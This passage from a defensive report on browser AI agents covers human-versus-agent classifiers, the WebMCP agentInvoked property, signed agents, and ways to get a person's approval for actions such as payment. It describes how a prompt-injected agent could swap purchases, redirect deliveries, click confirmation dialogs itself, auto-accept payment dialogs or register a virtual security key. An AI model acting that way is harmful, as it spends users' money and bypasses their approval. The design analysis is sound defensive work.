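| Wang and colleagues | Seven | 56 students on the same site | Behaviour | F1 of 0.9994, falling to 0.63–0.80 on an unseen task |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Six | 40 visits from two machines | Network and browser details | 99.3% accuracy |
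| Kang and colleagues | Six | People given the same instructions | Network details and behaviour | 100% accuracy |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because the classifiers were separating different groups. In all four studies, the classifier selected from a fixed list of visitors included in its training data, but a public website will also get new agents and new versions of old ones. ChatGPT Agent's browser details changed while Wang and colleagues were collecting data.

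A classifier also needs time to collect enough data. In Wang and colleagues' tests, accuracy based on behaviour alone levelled off after about three minutes of activity, or about one minute when browser details were added. Kang and colleagues report an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests. A user may well confirm a payment before the website has enough data to classify the input reliably.

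Existing defences may do worse. When Wang and colleagues turned on the AI-blocking controls in Cloudflare's free service, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. Only Manus, which identifies itself to Cloudflare, did not. The researchers' own classifier recognised all seven, but they had trained it on those agents, so the comparison favours it.

### People who look like agents

Even the small error rates in these experiments would affect many people on a busy website. Choudhary and colleagues' three-class detectors recognised between 98.5% and 99.3% of human sessions and labelled the rest as bots. At those rates, a site with a million human sessions would misclassify between 7,000 and 15,000 of them. The number could be much higher, because people on a public site do more varied things than solve CAPTCHAs.

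One of Choudhary and colleagues' single-feature models found every agent but was useless, because it labelled every session as an agent, including human sessions. A buyer therefore needs to know a detection service's error rate on people as well as the share of agents it catches.

Assistive technology can produce many of the patterns that these classifiers use as signs of automation. Saying "click Confirm" to voice-control software may produce a click with no pointer movement before it. Dictation can insert a whole sentence without a keystroke, and a person using switch control may pause for a long time before each action. The most important behavioural feature in Wang and colleagues' combined classifier was whether the visitor pasted anything, but people with and without disabilities paste addresses and passwords every day.

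Neither Wang and colleagues nor Fayolle and colleagues report results for assistive-technology users, and Choudhary and colleagues' mouse recordings can't represent people who don't use a mouse. Overall accuracy could easily hide errors affecting these users. If 1% of visitors use voice control and a detector misclassifies all of them, its accuracy falls by only one percentage point. Before using such a detector, a website should test it separately with people who use screen readers, dictation and switches.

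Even a correct label gives a site little help in deciding whether to allow an action. A person might ask Claude to book a train ticket, and a reseller might use it to buy hundreds, but the page could receive the same kind of click from both. The classifier would also give a hijacked session the same label as a legitimate one, because the same automation software makes the clicks.

A website can reasonably use these guesses to separate agents from people in its visitor statistics or to slow down heavy automated traffic. Mistakes there are usually easy to correct. If the guess affects whether somebody can log in or pay, the site should give a suspicious session another check that disabled users can complete, rather than refuse it.

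## Deciding which actions still need a person

Neither the source of a click nor the pattern of a session shows whether an agent is following its user or an attacker. Anyone who builds a website or program that agents will operate therefore has to decide, action by action, what an agent may do alone. One way to decide takes three steps:

1. List the actions by what they change, such as "send a payment", and not by the buttons involved.
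2. For each action, assume that an attacker controls the agent and work out the worst result.
3. Let the agent act, label its action so that other software can treat it differently, or require the person.

The second step should assume a capable agent. In a presentation for W3C, Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, assumes that agents can inherit the user's identity from the browser, hold payment details and see what is on several sites. What matters then is how much harm the action could do in the user's accounts, and whether the user could undo it. For an online shop, the list might look like this:

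| Action | What a hijacked agent could do | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Search the catalogue | Steer the user towards one product | Let the agent act |
| Add goods to the basket | Add the wrong goods, which the user can remove | Let the agent act |
| Read past orders | Pass the user's address and purchases to someone else | Let the agent act only if it can't send data to other sites |
| Post a review | Publish something false, which the user can delete | Label the action |
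| Pay | Spend the user's money | Require the person |
| Change the delivery address | Send later orders to a thief | Require the person |
| Change the account's email address | Take over the account | Require the person |

Reading changes nothing, but it can expose secrets. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the page displayed as dots. Changing an account's email address is also risky. An attacker who can't make the agent pay might still get it to replace the address, then reset the password and pay without the agent. An action that can remove or replace an approval therefore needs an approval at least as strong.

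*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists when Google's agent in Chrome asks the user first. It asks before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before signing in with a saved password. Chrome uses a fixed list to identify the sensitive sites. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, since a model may have to identify them. A shop shouldn't rely on that pause to protect its customers.

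### Labelling a form submission with WebMCP

Chrome's documentation calls an agent's simulated clicks and typing "actuation", as PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last* explains. WebMCP is a proposed alternative in which a page offers its functions to agents as named tools. A developer can turn an ordinary HTML form into a tool by adding a name and a description. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Declarative API*, describe what happens next:

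1. The agent calls the tool and supplies values for the fields.
2. The browser moves the focus to the form and fills it in where the user can see it.
3. The user checks the form and clicks Submit.
4. The browser dispatches a submit event whose agentInvoked property is true.

If the developer adds the attribute toolautosubmit to the form, the browser submits it without waiting for the user. That suits a search box but not a payment form. The page can use agentInvoked to add a check of its own:

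```
form.addEventListener("submit", (event) => {
    if (event.agentInvoked) {
        event.preventDefault();
        requestApprovalOnPhone();
    }
});
```

In Chrome, agentInvoked is true even when the user has to submit the form, although the name suggests that the agent submitted it. Doug Parker (2026) reported this behavior in *Early Feedback from the Angular Team*, and François Beaufort, who works on Chrome's documentation, replied that the property indicates whether the browser's agent filled in the form. Parker suggested calling it agentPopulated or agentParticipated, either of which would be clearer.

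Parker found another problem that affects what the user approves. When the agent filled in a form, Chrome didn't dispatch the events that many web applications use to detect changes. Such an application keeps its own copy of the data, so the form on the screen could show the agent's values while the application still held the old ones. A user who checked an order on the screen might then submit a different one. Parker tested an early version in March 2026, and the problem may have been fixed since.

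The property also covers only forms that an agent filled in through WebMCP:

| How the form was completed | agentInvoked |
|---|---|
| The user fills it in and clicks Submit | false |
| The agent fills it in through WebMCP and the user clicks Submit | true |
| The agent fills it in through WebMCP and toolautosubmit submits it | true |
| The agent fills it in through WebMCP, then clicks Submit through the DevTools protocol | Probably true |
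| The agent types and clicks through SendInput or the DevTools protocol | Probably false |

The fourth row shows the limit of leaving Submit to the user. An agent with another control path can click the button itself, and the documentation mentions nothing that would stop it. Dominic Farolino of Google, who works on the proposal, told a meeting in August that the API can't verify whether a human is in control, according to the minutes in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026). The default helps agent makers who want to leave the decision to the user, but an attacker who controls the agent can ignore it.

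WebMCP also lets a page register a JavaScript function as a tool, which runs without a Submit button when an agent calls it. In August, Farolino reported about 172 million registrations of such functions in Chrome's trial, compared with about 20,000 for forms. A page may register its tools each time it loads, so these figures don't count websites or actions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the Submit default applies to a small share of tools.

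Developers can attach hints to functions (tools). Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that websites mark a tool with consequentialHint if it does something significant, such as transferring money, so that the agent or the browser can ask the user first. A tool that changes nothing can carry readOnlyHint. The draft specification also includes requestUserInteraction(), a method that lets a tool request user interaction while it runs. Chrome for Developers (2026) separately advises agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hints clearly state otherwise.

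These hints help protect customers only if the shop is honest, because a dishonest shop can label a payment as read-only. The team behind Safari's WebKit engine opposes WebMCP partly for this reason. *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* (hidde.blog) quotes the team's objection that nothing guarantees that a tool's "declared intent matches its actual behavior".

WebMCP was still experimental in October 2026. Chrome for Developers (2026) calls it a proposed standard, and the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* states that the proposal is not on W3C's standards track. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* approves a trial on public websites in Chrome versions 149 to 156, and the trial in Edge ends on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *WebMCP*. In May, the group developing WebMCP asked other W3C groups for a review. Nobody had drafted a formal threat model at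 that point, according to the minutes from W3C (2026). On 21 September, W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews new web features, still had no agreed position, and one member noted that the permission layer was missing.

### Signed agents and separate accounts

The agentInvoked property doesn't identify the agent, but a website can identify some agents by a signature on their requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, began work in 2025 on a scheme for this called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. The website checks the signature, which expires after a set time, against the public key. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT Agent signs its requests in a similar way.

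A valid signature is far better evidence of who operates an agent than mouse movements are, because only someone with the private key can produce it. A shop could let a recognised agent browse and fill a basket but not pay. The signature doesn't show why a request was made, though, and an agent taken over by a prompt injection still sends requests with a valid signature. A missing signature is weak evidence of a person, since an agent working inside the user's own browser usually sends that browser's ordinary unsigned requests.

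On the user's computer, a separate operating-system account can do a similar job. In late 2025, Microsoft began previewing an "agent workspace" for Windows 11, which runs an agent under its own account and on its own desktop while the user keeps working. An administrator has to turn the feature on, and Windows limits the agent to certain folders, such as Documents and Downloads. Unlike a standing permission to click anywhere on the user's own desktop, this setup lets Windows record which account did what and keeps clicks on the agent's desktop from reaching prompts on the user's.

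If the user signs the agent in to their own bank account, the separation ends at the browser, because the bank will treat the agent's requests as the customer's. It is safer to give the agent its own login with fewer rights, where the service offers one, or a payment card with a low limit. A £30 limit caps the loss even if nobody notices an attack, so the user may not need to approve each small purchase.

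### Why a "Yes" button is not enough

The obvious way to require a person is a dialog with a "Yes" button. Participants in a November 2025 W3C session on browser agents raised two objections to such dialogs, according to the session's minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (W3C, 2025).

Alan Buxey objected that an agent can click "yes" itself when a site asks for confirmation. The DevTools protocol has a command for answering a page's pop-up dialogs, so a program can do this without finding the button.

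The other objection was that people tire of confirmations. One participant called this "the single biggest problem" with keeping a human in the loop. Roesner and Kohlbrenner agree, citing earlier research in which people missed warnings or failed to act on them, and frequent prompts led to less secure behaviour. Attackers have exploited this. In 2022 Uber reported that an attacker with a contractor's password kept trying to log in, sending the contractor an approval request each time, until the contractor accepted one.

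Another participant suggested asking the user for approval once, at the start of a task. The user would let the agent read and act in Gmail, for example, and the agent would be logged out of everything else. This replaces many prompts with one and limits where a hijacked agent can act. But the user answers before the agent has chosen anything, so the approval can cover which sites the agent uses but not what it buys there. Chrome's agent works similarly, except that a separate model decides which sites are relevant.

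A site could also cause fatigue if it were free to signal that the agent should fetch its user. It might do so at every step, until the user approved whatever appeared. When the discussion turned to allowing such signals, one participant predicted a "bad outcome". The browser or the agent's software should therefore control how often prompts appear.

W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft that the TAG published in August and W3C hasn't endorsed, takes the same view. It counts AI systems that act on websites for a user as user agents, like browsers. Under the draft, they must put the user's interests before their maker's, and when they act automatically they must "clearly communicate those actions and their consequences". They should also choose when and how often to explain things so that explanations help without distracting. The draft doesn't list the actions that need a person or explain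 how to prove that a person approved one.

### Four ways to get a person's approval

A prompt can be useful if the agent's software can't reach it, like the administrator prompts that Windows shows on a separate desktop by default. A prompt in another account or on another computer can work the same way. An answer must have come by a route the agent's software can't use, though a reprogrammed USB stick could still have sent it. The prompt can also show the details of the action, provided that the program displaying it gets them from a source the agent can't alter. A protected desktop is a problem for people whose assistive software doesn't run on it. Windows' own Narrator does, but other tools may need special installation.

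A security key is a small device that plugs into the computer or connects wirelessly, and it won't approve anything until somebody touches it. WebAuthn, the web standard for using such keys, calls this a test of user presence. The website sends a random number, and the browser combines it with the site's address. After the touch, the key signs the result with a private key that stays inside the device. The signed data includes a byte of flags, which the server can read once it has checked the signature:

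```
const flags = authenticatorData[32];
const userPresent  = (flags & 0x01) !== 0;
const userVerified = (flags & 0x04) !== 0;
```

An agent's clicks and keystrokes can't produce that touch, though a click sent through the DevTools protocol probably does count as user activation on a page. The server also gets a signed record. Research on input attestation aimed to provide the same kind of record for ordinary keyboards and mice.

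Software can sometimes approve a security key request without a physical touch. Password managers can act as security keys and may set the user-present bit after a click in their own window. An agent might be able to make that click. A site that needs a physical touch can ask for proof of the key's make and model when the user registers it. The DevTools protocol also includes a virtual security key for testing, which can approve requests automatically. The virtual key can't sign for a key the user has already registered, but a hijacked agent could register it as a new key if the site doesn't require approval from an existing one.

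Most security keys have no screen, so a touch doesn't show that the person knew what they were approving. If the agent starts a payment just when the user expects to be asked for the key, the user may touch it without reading the browser's dialog. Touching the key is also hard for some people, such as someone who operates a computer by voice and can't reach it.

A fingerprint adds evidence that the right person is present. With WebAuthn, the device compares the finger with one enrolled earlier and sets the user-verified bit if they match. It sets the same bit for a face or a PIN, so the server can't tell from the bit alone that anyone used a fingerprint. An agent that has learned a PIN or password may be able to type it. In the November session, a participant described automation tools that ask users to put their password manager's master password in a file for the agent, and a password prompt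 may not stop an agent that can read that file.

A fingerprint reader shows no more about the action than a security key does. People who have no usable fingerprints or can't hold a finger still on the sensor need another method, usually a PIN. Entering the PIN is safer on a device that the agent can't operate.

Confirmation on a second device, such as a phone, can combine a separate screen with a fingerprint. The phone gets the details directly from the bank or shop and displays them. An agent on the computer can't alter that display or press the confirm button, provided it can't control the phone from the computer. Apple's iPhone Mirroring, for instance, lets a user operate an iPhone from a Mac, and an agent that can click on the Mac might be able to use it too. Codes sent by text message are weaker still, because many people's computers display their phone's messages.

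The user has to own a second device, keep it charged and be able to operate both devices. A 30-second limit may be too short for someone who uses a switch or a screen reader, so the request should stay open longer or let the user ask for more time.

| Method | What it proves | Does the person see what they approve? | Who may have difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt the agent can't reach | Input came by a route closed to the agent | Yes, if the details come from a trusted source | People whose assistive software doesn't work in the prompt |
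| Touch on a security key | Somebody touched a registered key | Not on the key | People who can't reach or press it |
| Fingerprint | An enrolled finger was on the sensor, if the device accepts nothing else | Not on the sensor | People without usable fingerprints or with limited hand control |
| Confirmation on a second device | Somebody able to use that device approved | Yes, on its own screen | People who can't manage two devices or a short time limit |

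### An agent that fills a basket and must pay

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a kettle and two packs of coffee filters for no more than £60. The agent searches, compares prices and fills a basket that comes to £52. None of this needs a person, because the user can still empty the basket. A person does need to approve the payment, because the purchase may be hard to reverse.

A question like "Pay £52?" isn't enough. A product review containing a prompt injection could have persuaded the agent to replace the kettle with a gift card at the same price, or to send the parcel to another address. The total would still be £52, and the shop's name would be correct. The approval therefore has to display:

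- the name of the business that will receive the money;
- each item, with its quantity and price;
- the total, including delivery, and the currency;
- the delivery address, or the email address for a gift card;
- the card to charge, and whether the payment will repeat.

Part of this already exists in Secure Payment Confirmation, a W3C specification that Chrome supports. The browser shows the payee, amount and card in its own dialog, and the user approves with WebAuthn. The signature covers those details, so the bank can check that the payment matches what the dialog displayed. W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2025) records a proposal by Vasilii Trofimchuk of the payments company Block to add the individual items, with checkout by AI agents as one of the uses. This would show the user the gift card, but not a changed address.

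The dialog is less dependable if the agent drives Chrome through the DevTools protocol. For testing, the protocol has a command that accepts the payment dialog automatically. A hijacked agent that could send this command might leave the user with only a request for a fingerprint and no details to read. In that case the approval should move to the user's phone:

1. The agent finishes the basket and asks to pay.
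2. The shop freezes the order, so that nobody can change it during the approval.
3. The shop sends the complete order to its app on the user's phone.
4. The user reads the order there and approves it with a fingerprint or a PIN.
5. The phone signs the order together with a number that the shop will accept only once.
6. The shop checks the signature, charges the card and ships exactly what the user approved.

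If the agent changes anything after the second step, the shop has to start a new approval. The user must also have linked the phone to the account beforehand, by a process the agent couldn't complete alone.

This procedure doesn't ensure that the user gets a good deal. In the November session, one participant asked what would stop a site from using prompt injection to steer an agent towards a slightly overpriced product. The purchase would stay within the price limit, and the approval would display it accurately. Showing the user's original request and a few cheaper alternatives next to the order might help, but if the hijacked agent chose those alternatives, they would be no more reliable than its original choice.

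The user also has to be able to approve the order on their phone. A blind user needs the screen reader to read out the items, total and address before it reaches the "Approve" button. Somebody who uses an agent because they can't use the shop's website may not be able to use its app either. The shop could offer them a phone call in which staff read out the order, or let them name someone they trust to approve it.

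No W3C standard yet covers the whole exchange. In May, Ian Jacobs, who chairs W3C's payments group, wrote that the direction would be clearer after a September workshop and would also depend on work with other bodies, including FIDO, which develops standards for security keys (ianbjacobs, 2026). The workshop's programme, W3C and GS1's *E-commerce for Humans and AI Agents* (2026), included a session by Google on a common protocol for purchases by agents. Until such a protocol specifies what an approval must display, each shop and bank has to decide what to show.
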